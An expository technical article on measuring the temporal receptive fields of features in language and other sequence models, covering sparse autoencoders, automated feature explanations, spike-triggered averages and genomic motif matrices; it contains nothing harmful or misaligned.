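# Temporal Receptive Fields of Features in Sequence Models

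## Features, sequence models and temporal receptive fields

The temporal receptive field of a feature in a neural network describes which past inputs change the feature's value, how far back those inputs lie, and whether they raise or lower the value. The term "receptive field" comes from the study of nerve cells, where the receptive field of a retinal cell is the small patch of the visual field in which the cell responds to light. The same idea applies to any system that processes a sequence step by step, such as a language model processing a text or a speech recogniser processing a recording. Some quantities inside such a system closely follow the current input, while others depend on a word forty positions back or on input accumulated over several pages.

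A sequence model takes inputs $x_0, \ldots, x_T$ and produces an output at every step. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) adds one constraint, that the output at time $t$ may depend only on $x_0, \ldots, x_t$. In a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token occupies one position.

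### Reading a feature off a model

At each position in a sequence, each layer of the model holds a vector, often of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A feature is a single number computed from that vector by the same rule at every position, and its value at a given position is its activation. Over a text, the feature therefore gives a series of activations, much as an electrode records one neuron's firing over time.

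Usage in the literature is looser than this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the model's representation and warn that the same word can refer to different target quantities in different papers. "Activation" often means the entire vector at a token, as in the glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025). The scalar sense is convenient for questions about time because the classical methods for neurons take one response per time step.

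The simplest feature is a single unit, meaning one entry of the vector. Units are easy to record but often hard to describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing at once, in brains as well as artificial networks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A receptive field measured for such a unit would blend the receptive fields for these unrelated kinds of input.

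Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the model's vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Write $z_t$ for the model's vector at position $t$ in some layer. In the basic version that Shu and colleagues describe, an encoder computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_t W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector as

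$$\hat z_t = h_t W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\|z_t - \hat z_t\|_2^2 + \alpha \|h_t\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $h_t$ to zero, with a strength set by $\alpha$. Each entry of $h_t$ is a latent, which is a feature in the scalar sense. To compute a latent's values on a text, a researcher runs the text through the model, stores $z_t$ at every position and applies the encoder to each stored vector separately.

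The dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they describe. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The SAEs for the language model GPT-2 in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 latents for a vector of 768 numbers, roughly 43 times as many. Few latents are active at once. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 active latents per token.

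### How past inputs reach the present

A temporal convolutional network computes each layer's value at time $s$ from a fixed set of current and earlier values in the layer below. For a filter $f$ with $k$ weights, Bai and colleagues write the operation as $F(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)\, x_{s - d \cdot i}$, where the dilation $d$ is the number of steps between weighted inputs. One layer extends $(k-1)d$ steps back, and these distances add up across stacked layers. Three layers with $k = 3$ and dilations of 1, 2 and 4 extend $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ steps back, so a unit in the top layer can depend only on the current input and the 14 before it, whatever the sequence contains.

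A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a fixed-length vector that it updates at each step from the previous state and the current input. Past inputs affect later steps only through this vector. Bai and colleagues point out that the network can discard the observed sequence because the state summarizes it. In the simplest linear case, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, unrolling the recursion gives $h_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \lambda^{\tau} x_{t-\tau}$. Every past input still contributes, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ an input 22 steps back has about a tenth of the weight of the current one. According to *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023), the weights of a linear recurrent network are sums of exponentials that extend back without limit, while those of a linear convolutional network stop at a finite distance. Yet the convolutional networks that Bai and colleagues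 tested retained information for substantially longer than the recurrent ones.

A causal transformer keeps one vector per position, the residual stream, and each block adds to that vector in two stages. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes this stream as the main thoroughfare for information in the architecture. One stage, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions. It compares the vector at position $t$ with the vectors at positions up to and including $t$, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the one at $t$. Attention can therefore access a token a thousand positions back as directly as the previous one, provided it lies within the model's context. The weights also depend on content, so the same feature may depend on the preceding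 word in one sentence and on a word from the first page in the next.

### Receptive fields, from space to time

The physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the term "receptive field" in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin where a touch could trigger the scratch reflex. In 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline began applying it to single cells in the frog retina. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2013) gives the modern definition for vision as the region of the visual field in which a cell responds to stimuli.

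That definition covers only space, as most measurements did for a long time. DeAngelis, Ohzawa and Freeman (1993), in *Spatiotemporal Organization of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, argued that a fuller description needs both space and time, and mapped 233 simple cells that way. Simple cells are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to bars and edges at a particular orientation. The review *Receptive-field dynamics in the central visual pathways* (1995) reports that the field's spatial layout changes over time in most cells. Light at one spot may excite a cell at one delay and suppress it at another, a reversal that a purely spatial map averages over.

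A visual system cannot access future inputs, so its receptive fields extend in only one direction in time, unlike in space. Lindeberg makes this limit an axiom, and *Firing-rate based network modeling of the dLGN circuit*, a modelling study of a relay station between eye and cortex, accordingly sets the receptive field to zero for inputs that come after the response. Bai and colleagues place the same restriction on sequence models.

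Researchers already use the phrase "temporal receptive field" for units in artificial networks. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a simulation whose connections follow the measured wiring of a fly's brain. It defines the temporal receptive field of a cell type as its response over time to one brief flash at the centre of its view, minus its resting value. This procedure does not transfer directly to text, because text has no equivalent of darkness before a flash. Every position holds some token, so a token's effect is always relative to another token that could have stood there.

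### Lags, kernels and the linear-nonlinear model

The lag $\tau$ is the number of steps between an input and the later position at which one reads the feature. The current token has lag 0 and the one before it lag 1. A kernel is a set of weights, one for each lag and each input dimension, that a linear filter applies to the past. The linear-nonlinear (LN) model combines a kernel with a fixed curve:

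$$r_t = f\Big(\sum_{\tau=0}^{\tau_{\max}} k_\tau \cdot x_{t-\tau}\Big).$$

Here $x_{t-\tau}$ is the input vector at lag $\tau$, $k_\tau$ is the vector of weights for that lag, $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest lag the model includes, and $r_t$ is the predicted response. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, stress that $f$ is static, meaning that its output depends only on the present value of the sum. The model's memory of past inputs is therefore entirely in the kernel.

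For text, each token can be a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The product $k_\tau \cdot x_{t-\tau}$ is then the kernel's weight for that token at lag $\tau$. Suppose a feature responds to the English city of York but not to New York. Its kernel could have a weight of $+1$ on "York" at lag 0, a weight of $-1$ on "New" at lag 1, and zeros elsewhere, with ReLU as the curve $f$. "In York" gives a sum of 1, so the response is 1. "New York" gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so there is no response. "New shoes" gives $-1$, which ReLU turns into 0.

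Kernels quickly become large as the number of input dimensions and lags grows. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a kernel for sound split into 64 frequency channels over ten time steps needs 640 weights. A language model with 768-dimensional input vectors and 100 lags would need 76,800. A common way to reduce this number is to assume that the kernel is separable, meaning that it is one profile over input dimensions multiplied by one profile over lags. This would reduce the 76,800 weights to 868. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* makes this assumption for its baseline LN model. A separable kernel can't represent the York feature, which puts its weight on "York" at lag 0 and on "New" at lag 1, because the profile over words can only be scaled up or down from lag to lag.

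The LN model also assumes that an input at lag 5 contributes the same amount to the sum regardless of the input at lag 4, and that two input histories with equal sums produce the same response. Content-dependent attention weights violate the first assumption, so the LN model only approximates transformer features. The model is still useful because its kernel is easy to interpret. *Receptive Field Inference with Localized Priors* explains that the kernel shows how a neuron sums its inputs over space and time, and that it can also be viewed as the stimulus pattern that drives the neuron best.

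### Receptive field, integration window and persistence

Three properties of a feature can each seem to describe how long its memory is, and the literature does not always distinguish them. The temporal receptive field describes which inputs affect the feature, at which lags and in which direction. The integration window is only the range of lags within which inputs noticeably change the feature, regardless of their content. Persistence is how long the feature's signal stays elevated after it activates.

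Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, define the integration window as the stretch of time within which stimuli can alter a response and beyond which they have no effect. In ferret auditory cortex, they found that neurons' windows ranged from about 15 to 150 milliseconds. The definition does not depend on a kernel, so it also covers features that no LN model fits. But it leaves out much of what a receptive field contains. A feature for New York and a feature for the English York can both have a window of two tokens, although "New" at lag 1 raises the first feature's activation and lowers the second's. The literature does not always keep windows and receptive fields distinct. *The brain and its time* reports a definition of "temporal receptive windows" close to that of Sabat and colleagues, then roughly equates these windows with the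 temporal receptive fields of single cells.

Persistence looks forward from the activation, where the other two look back from it. Luo and colleagues measure it for SAE latents. Let $p_t$ be the strength of the model's vector along the latent's decoder direction. Their measure at $\tau$ tokens after an activation is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]},$$

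where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tokens. A value of 1 means that the signal has kept its full height above the baseline, and 0 means that it has returned to the baseline.

A feature can have high persistence without any memory. For example, a feature that equals 1 when the current word is French and 0 otherwise has a receptive field with weights only at lag 0 and an integration window of one token. Suppose that a tenth of the text in a collection is French, and that nine in ten words in the French documents trigger the feature, the rest being names and numbers. The feature's overall average is then 0.09, but once it has been active, its average at any later word of the same document is about 0.9. With the activation in place of $p_t$, persistence is $(0.9 - 0.09)/(1 - 0.09) \approx 0.89$. It stays at that level until the document ends because the later words are mostly French too,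 and the feature responds to each one separately.

As a control, Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with sequences stitched together from sentences of different documents, and the signal faded faster in the stitched sequences. In these sequences, the measure for the French feature would fall to 0 as soon as the sentence ended. The measure therefore depends partly on the continuity of the text, and we can't tell from it alone whether the model carried a signal forward or the text supplied it again.

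A feature can also have a long integration window but activate only briefly. For example, a feature that is active only on a closing bracket whose partner lies more than forty tokens back has an integration window of over forty tokens, but each activation lasts for one position. Similar behavior seems to be common in practice. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions across a context instead of varying smoothly. Sabat and colleagues point out that a longer response in neurons does not imply a longer integration window either, because a system can sustain activity without integrating anything new.

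### One position is more than one token

The SAE equations contain only $z_t$, the model's vector at a single position, and it is tempting to conclude that a latent describes a single token. In a transformer that holds only at the very bottom, before the first attention layer. Above it, $z_t$ is itself a function of the text so far, and the activation of latent $j$ is

$$h_{t,j} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F(x_0, \ldots, x_t) \cdot w_j + b_j\big),$$

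where $F$ stands for everything the model computes up to that layer, $w_j$ is the latent's column of encoder weights and $b_j$ its bias. A latent can therefore have an integration window of hundreds of tokens even though its encoder takes in one vector.

A standard SAE has no memory of its own. Luo and colleagues point out that the model's vectors integrate the preceding context, but the SAE encodes each vector without reference to the latents at earlier positions. *Priors in Time* (2025) traces this to the training objective, which amounts to assuming that latents are independent over time. Any dependence on earlier tokens therefore comes from the underlying model. One can test for this dependence by holding the token at position $t$ fixed and changing the tokens before it. If the latent's activation changes, the change must come from context already in $z_t$.

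## What explanations from single positions get wrong

Researchers who want to know what a latent responds to rarely run that test. They usually collect the passages where the latent is most active and describe what the tokens at its peaks have in common, which produces a single-position explanation. Because a dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, language models usually write and grade these descriptions.

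### The automated pipeline

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure at OpenAI and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these as lists of tokens paired with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description. A language model acting as a simulator then used the description to predict the activation for every token in a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

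The project's contribution notes mention overly broad explanations and several context-sensitive neurons, including one that responds to breaks in a pattern. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested the published descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

Describing features with language models has become much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, against roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. To test a description, the scorer now usually answers yes-or-no questions instead of simulating the feature's activations. In detection, it decides whether an excerpt contains anything that would activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens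 fit the description. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 100 excerpts per latent, half of which activated it, and covered 540 latents for about $50.

Context enters this pipeline only through the excerpts, so their length matters. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the excerpts stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Those for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the active ones peak on the ninth token, which leaves eight tokens of earlier context. The eight tokens after the peak can't have influenced it, because the model is causal. The benchmark SAEBench uses 21-token excerpts, and newer Neuronpedia runs for the model Gemma-2-2B use 127. In a 17-token excerpt, the feature from the earlier example, which fires on closing brackets whose opening bracket is far back, would look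 like a feature for closing brackets in general.

A longer excerpt doesn't solve the whole problem, because the marks show where the feature was active, not which inputs activated it. Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, as Chen reconstructs them, mark every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum.

### A comma after ten legal words

Consider a feature that keeps a fading average of legal vocabulary:

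$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for a legal word and 0 for anything else. Starting from zero, ten legal words in a row bring it to $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.651$. If a comma follows, the activation there is $0.9 \times 0.651 = 0.586$. The comma has contributed nothing to this. The most recent legal word accounts for 0.09 of it and the oldest for 0.035. Had an eleventh legal word stood in the comma's place, the activation would have been 0.686.

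If we cut a 17-token excerpt around the peak, with only non-legal tokens after the tenth legal word, the 0.3 rule gives a threshold of 0.195.

| Token in the excerpt | Activation | Marked | Token's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd legal word (start of excerpt) | 0.190 | no | 0.1 |
| 3rd legal word | 0.271 | yes | 0.1 |
| 10th legal word (peak) | 0.651 | yes | 0.1 |
| Comma | 0.586 | yes | 0 |
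| 8th token after the peak | 0.280 | yes | 0 |

The rule marks 16 of the 17 tokens, eight of which contribute nothing. It does not mark the second legal word, and the first is outside the excerpt.

An explainer model working from these marks could easily attribute the feature to the wrong tokens, for instance by describing it as "legal terms and nearby punctuation". Fuzzing would even give that description a higher score than "legal words", which better describes what drives the feature. A scorer given only "legal words" should reject a marked comma, and the pipeline would count that as a mistake.

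But "legal words" is incomplete too, because it leaves out how the feature's activation depends on the number of legal words in a row. One legal word in a novel raises the activation to only 0.1, and it takes seven in a row to pass 0.5. A reader of the description would expect a strong response to a single word.

A different mistake is to read activation carried over after the peak as a new detection. The activation stays above half its peak for six tokens after the last legal word, even if the text has moved on to cooking. Anyone counting marked tokens would find eight new instances of legal language in a stretch that has none.

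### Why a good score doesn't rule this out

Scores do not reliably expose descriptions that name the wrong inputs, although such descriptions should predict activations badly on new text. In Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 runs, a scorer can do well without the explanation because inactive excerpts carry more marks than active ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of marks on inactive excerpts and classifies each excerpt by counting its marks, without using the explanation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on active and inactive excerpts, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

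Simulation on the same short excerpts has a similar weakness, because guessing that a feature responds briefly to one token scores well. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.732, while Jev, a commercial model that Chen used as a simulator, reached 0.478 with the real explanation.

The explanations still carry some information about their features. On 64-token excerpts cut at random offsets, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the feature's own explanation and 0.013 with another feature's. Chen did not find that the flaws change how features rank.

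Comparisons between SAEs are less reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A modest gain in score is therefore weak evidence that one SAE describes context better than another.

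### The independence assumption in standard SAEs

*Priors in Time*, by Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Can Rager and colleagues, locates part of the problem before any explanation is written, in the SAE itself. In Bayesian terms, minimising the SAE's training objective means finding the most probable latents under a prior, which is a distribution assumed in advance. Because the sparsity penalties add across positions, the prior is a product:

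$$P(h_1, \ldots, h_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\alpha \|h_t\|_1\big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector of all latents at position $t$. The product form means that latents at different positions are independent. Its factors are identical, so the expected number of active latents is the same at position 5 as at position 500. The paper proves the equivalent result for other common designs, including TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents per token, and BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average number.

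This prior does not force the trained latents to be independent, and the French feature described earlier could still stay active for a whole document. The objective simply does not reward continuity. The limit on active latents may be a bigger problem. If the limit is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the vectors vary locally, an SAE with low error must switch between sets of latents even for neighbouring vectors. A slowly drifting state could then appear as a series of short-lived latents.

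To test whether real models fit the assumption, the team analyzed vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured dimensionality at position $t$ as $1/\mathrm{tr}(C_t^2)$, where $C_t$ is the average of $z_t z_t^\top$ over many texts and each $z_t$ has length 1. This equals $k$ if the vectors spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. Dimensionality rose steadily with position, but stayed almost flat when the team shuffled the positions within each text. The similarity between vectors a fixed number of tokens apart also changed along the text, so the signal is non-stationary. A kernel fitted to all positions at once would average over that change.

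In another test, a linear combination of the preceding 500 vectors could reconstruct up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of that is chance, since 500 random directions would cover about a fifth of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The rest is real dependence over time, but the continuity of the text could explain some of it, as with persistence.

### Splitting the predictable from the new

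The team's alternative is the Temporal Feature Analyzer, called a Temporal SAE in the conference version of the paper. It splits the model's vector into two parts, $z_t = z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}$. An attention layer computes the predictable part, $z_{p,t}$, from the earlier vectors, with weights that depend on the current one. A standard sparse encoder then describes the remainder, $z_{n,t}$, which is the novel part. The sparsity limit and the assumption of independence over time apply only to the novel part.

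The analyzer, trained on Gemma-2-2B vectors from a billion tokens, had the same reconstruction error on web text as a BatchTopK SAE (0.139). The researchers also used a Fourier transform to separate the model's vectors into slow and fast components, then measured how similar each component was to the learned codes, with 1 being a perfect match. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one. BatchTopK scored 0.35 and 0.54, so a standard SAE favours the fast component but retains some of the slow one.

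For the event-boundary test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and labelled the events. If a code follows events, two tokens from the same event should have similar codes and two from different events should not.

| Code | Same event | Different events |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| TopK SAE | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The difference is large, but the similarity is measured between whole codes, so a low score doesn't rule out individual latents that track events. Suppose 100 equally strong latents are active at each token, and 12 of them stay on throughout an event while the others change. The similarity would be 0.12, about what the standard SAEs scored, even though those 12 latents would track the event perfectly. The analyzer also averages over earlier tokens, which by itself makes neighbouring codes alike. But averaging alone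 would blur the boundaries between events, so the near-zero similarity across events counts in the analyzer's favour.

The other main test uses garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong parse before a later word corrects it. In "The old man the boat", the verb is "man". The researchers compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat", and measured the similarity between the codes for the verb and the subject. With BatchTopK, the similarity was 0.05 in the garden-path sentences and 0.44 in the controls, while with the predictable code it was 0.47 and 0.44, respectively. They interpret the predictable code's similar values as a sign that it keeps both parses available until the object resolves the ambiguity.

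Stability may not be the right criterion. A causal model processes "man" before "the boat", so reading "old man" as a noun phrase is reasonable at that point. A code that differs between "old man" and "sailors man" may correctly reflect the context. The control sentences also contain different words or punctuation, which would change a token-level code anyway.

An experiment with interventions provides stronger evidence. The model read random walks over a three-by-three grid of words, so it could learn which words were neighbours only from the context. Replacing the predictable code with that of another grid word shifted the model's next-word predictions as the grid implied for four of the nine words. The same edit with standard SAE codes worked for none of them.

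### What per-token features can still do

Ordinary SAE latents can still pick up the context in the model's vectors. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) showed this on garden-path sentences too. The study scored each latent by its causal contribution to the continuations that fit each reading, then strengthened or weakened the top latents to change the model's preferred reading. The people interpreting those latents knew which ambiguity to look for. A judge with a long enough excerpt might also work out that a feature depends on an earlier clause, though the marks wouldn't help.

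*Priors in Time* reports an exception in a deeper layer of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, where the predictable part no longer dominated. The paper suggests that standard SAEs may suit such layers. Its tests compare codes, and none of them checks whether a written explanation names the wrong token.

Chen's data give a rough idea of how common the comma problem could be. Across 500 random latents from one layer of GPT-2 small, active excerpts had an average of 1.9 marked tokens out of 17. Every active excerpt has at least one marked token, so no more than about 6% of them could have 16, as the legal feature does. Strong carry-over is therefore uncommon in that dictionary. Its rarity may partly reflect what SAEs find rather than what the model computes. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, one of several proposals for SAEs with memory, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026)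 argue that standard SAEs often recover only token-specific or highly local concepts.

A feature with few marks can still have a long integration window, but there is some evidence about window length too. Chen recomputed activations on the short GPT-2 excerpts alone, preceded by the usual start-of-text token. For the median feature, the recomputed activations correlated at 0.978 with the stored values, so text before the excerpt apparently made little difference to where a typical feature was active. However, the correlation does not reflect overall changes in strength, and the median does not describe the minority of features with long windows.

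Misattribution follows from the arithmetic for features that accumulate evidence. It is plausible for some latents in real dictionaries, but its frequency is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing, for each latent, the tokens named in its explanation with the tokens whose replacement changes its activation.

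## The spike-triggered average and its version for tokens

The simplest way to measure earlier inputs as well as the token at the peak is to take the stretch of input before each activation, line the stretches up by lag and average them. Inputs unrelated to the feature tend to cancel, leaving those that raise it. Physiologists call the result the spike-triggered average (STA) because the neurons they study respond in brief electrical pulses called spikes.

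### From spikes to graded activations

Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, defines the STA as the sum of the stimuli that preceded each spike, divided by the number of spikes:

$$a = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, s_t}{\sum_t r_t}.$$

Here $s_t$ is one vector that holds the inputs at all lags up to $\tau_{\max}$, measured as deviations from their mean, and $r_t$ is the number of spikes at time $t$.

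The formula works equally well if $r_t$ is a graded activation, such as the value of an SAE latent. Strong activations then count for more than weak ones. If activations can be negative, as they can before a ReLU, the denominator may come close to zero. The covariance $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)\, s_t$ is then safer, where $\bar r$ is the mean activation and $T$ the number of steps. With enough data, it is proportional to the STA.

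The STA also gives an estimate of how far back a feature's inputs reach. Chichilnisky found that the STA of output cells in the macaque retina tapered to zero about 200 milliseconds before the spike, and took this as the length of the cells' memory.

### Why the average recovers the kernel

Suppose the feature follows the LN model, so that $r = f(k \cdot s)$, where $k$ is a single vector containing the kernel's weights for all lags. Suppose also that the input is Gaussian white noise, meaning the entries of $s$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. We can split $s$ into a part along $k$ and a part at right angles to it. The response depends only on the part along $k$. The other part is independent of the response and has mean zero, so it contributes nothing to the average, and the STA must lie along $k$.

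Its length follows from Stein's lemma, a result about normal variables that comes from integration by parts. For a normal variable $g$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_g^2$, the lemma gives $\mathbb{E}[g f(g)] = \sigma_g^2\, \mathbb{E}[f'(g)]$. For the whole vector, with $g = k \cdot s$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[s\, f(k \cdot s)] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[f'(g)]\; k,$$

and dividing by the mean response gives

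$$a = \frac{\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[f'(g)]}{\mathbb{E}[f(g)]}\; k.$$

The STA is therefore the kernel times a constant. For a ReLU, the slope is 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, so the mean slope is ½. The mean response is $\sigma |k| / \sqrt{2\pi}$, so the STA is about $1.25\,\sigma\, k/|k|$. Doubling every weight in the kernel does not change the STA, so it recovers the relative weights but not their overall size.

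Chichilnisky sets the kernel's size by convention, using the STA itself as the kernel, and then estimates the curve $f$ by computing $a \cdot s_t$ at every step, grouping steps with similar values and averaging the response in each group. For one macaque cell, the model predicted spike counts in a new trial with an error of 0.384 spikes per time bin. Using the average of nine earlier presentations of the same stimulus as the prediction gave an error of 0.382, so the model did almost as well.

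Chichilnisky's proof requires only spherical symmetry, meaning that any two input vectors of the same length are equally likely, so the noise need not be Gaussian. Each stimulus then has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the kernel $k$. Both have the same dot product with $k$, so they produce the same response. When the two are added, their components perpendicular to $k$ cancel, and the sum lies along $k$.

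The constant includes the mean slope of $f$ as a factor, so the STA vanishes when that mean is zero. For example, if $f(g) = g^2$, the slope is $2g$, which is negative as often as it is positive. The feature may depend strongly on its past inputs, but each input that activates it has an opposite that activates it equally, so the two cancel in the average. *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, excludes squaring and similar symmetric curves for this reason. A flat STA is therefore not evidence that a feature ignores the past, and spike-triggered covariance can recover many of the features that the STA misses in this way.

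Stein's lemma also covers features without a single kernel. For any smooth function $F$ of white Gaussian input, $\mathbb{E}[s\,F(s)] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(s)]$, so the STA is proportional to the feature's gradient averaged over the noise. If the feature combines several filters, the STA blends them. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that adds the half-squared outputs of four filters with different orientations. Its STA had a bright centre and a dark surround, with no orientation. Features in deep layers combine many simpler ones, so their STAs are likely to be blends too.

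The amount of data needed grows with the number of input dimensions. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the angular error of the estimate is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of spikes. They report that experiments in the visual cortex typically needed at least 100 spikes per dimension. At that rate, the 76,800-weight kernel from the earlier example would need about 7.7 million activations, or about 77 billion tokens of text for a latent that is active on one token in ten thousand.

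### Counting tokens instead of averaging vectors

For text, it is simpler to make a table with one entry for each lag $\tau$ and each token $v$:

$$A_\tau(v) = \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid x_{t-\tau} = v] - \mathbb{E}[h_t].$$

The table's entry for lag $\tau$ and token $v$ is the feature's mean activation when $v$ is $\tau$ positions back, minus the feature's overall mean. Filling the table requires running the model over many sequences and keeping a sum of activations and a count for each pair of lag and token.

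The table is closely related to the STA. If each token is a one-hot vector, the STA's entry for $v$ at lag $\tau$ is the share of total activation that occurs when $v$ is $\tau$ tokens back. Subtracting the token's ordinary frequency $p(v)$ leaves $p(v) A_\tau(v) / \mathbb{E}[h_t]$. The table omits the factor $p(v)$, which would make common tokens look important merely because they are common.

Vectors with a single 1 are far from spherically symmetric, so the proof for white noise does not apply. But the table has a guarantee of its own if one draws the token at each position independently. Write the activation as

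$$h_t = \bar h + \sum_\tau A_\tau(x_{t-\tau}) + R_t,$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation and $R_t$ is whatever the sum leaves out. Now average both sides over all sequences that have $v$ at lag $\tau$. The left side gives $\bar h + A_\tau(v)$, by definition. On the right, $\bar h$ and $A_\tau(v)$ appear as well, and the entries for every other lag average to zero because those tokens are independent of $v$. The remainder must therefore also average to zero, whichever token and lag we choose. No change to the table could then reduce the mean squared error, which makes it the best possible description of the feature as a sum of separate contributions from each token. It is the additive part of the feature's response, and the result holds whether or not the feature follows the LN model.

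The additive part can look quite different from the kernel. Take the earlier feature that responds to the English York but not to New York, with kernel weights of $+1$ on "York" at lag 0 and $-1$ on "New" at lag 1. Suppose that each of the two words makes up 1% of the independently drawn tokens. The feature's mean activation is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. Its mean is 0.99 when the current token is "York" and 0 when the previous token is "New", so

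$$A_0(\text{York}) = 0.99 - 0.0099 \approx 0.98, \qquad A_1(\text{New}) = 0 - 0.0099 \approx -0.01.$$

The two kernel weights were equally large, but one table entry is about a hundred times the other. "New" can only prevent an activation if "York" comes next, which happens 1% of the time. The additive description therefore predicts 0.98 for "New York", where the true activation is 0. If we averaged only over positions where the current token is "York", the entry for "New" would be $-0.99$, but we would have to know in advance which token to hold fixed. Schwartz and colleagues found a similar distortion in a simulation where only one element of each stimulus was nonzero. Some features have no additive part. If all tokens are equally common, a feature that is active when two tokens match is one example.

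### Motif matrices in genomics

Researchers who train convolutional networks on DNA routinely use a simplified version of this table. DNA has only four tokens, the nucleotides, and each first-layer filter covers a small, fixed number of positions.

*Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* describes the procedure. It scans a filter across every test sequence and drops the sequences in which the filter stays below 70% of its highest possible activation. From each remaining sequence, it cuts out the piece that activated the filter most. It then lines up the pieces and records the share of each nucleotide at each position, which gives a position probability matrix. The information at position $i$ is

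$$I_i = 2 + \sum_n q_{i,n} \log_2 q_{i,n},$$

with $q_{i,n}$ standing for the share of pieces that have nucleotide $n$ there. A position that always holds the same nucleotide scores 2 bits, and one where all four are equally common scores 0.

*DeepCpG*, which presents a network that predicts chemical marks on the DNA of single cells, keeps every window in which the activation exceeds half of the filter's maximum. The table and the matrix are then two forms of the same measurement. Let $b_t$ be 1 where the filter passes the threshold and 0 elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the table for $b_t$ is

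$$A_\tau(v) = P(b_t = 1)\left(\frac{P(x_{t-\tau} = v \mid b_t = 1)}{p(v)} - 1\right),$$

and the conditional probability in the fraction is an entry of the motif matrix. Suppose that a filter passes the threshold at 1% of positions, and that 70% of the windows have the nucleotide G in some place where chance would give 25%. The table entry for G is then $0.01 \times (0.7/0.25 - 1) = 0.018$.

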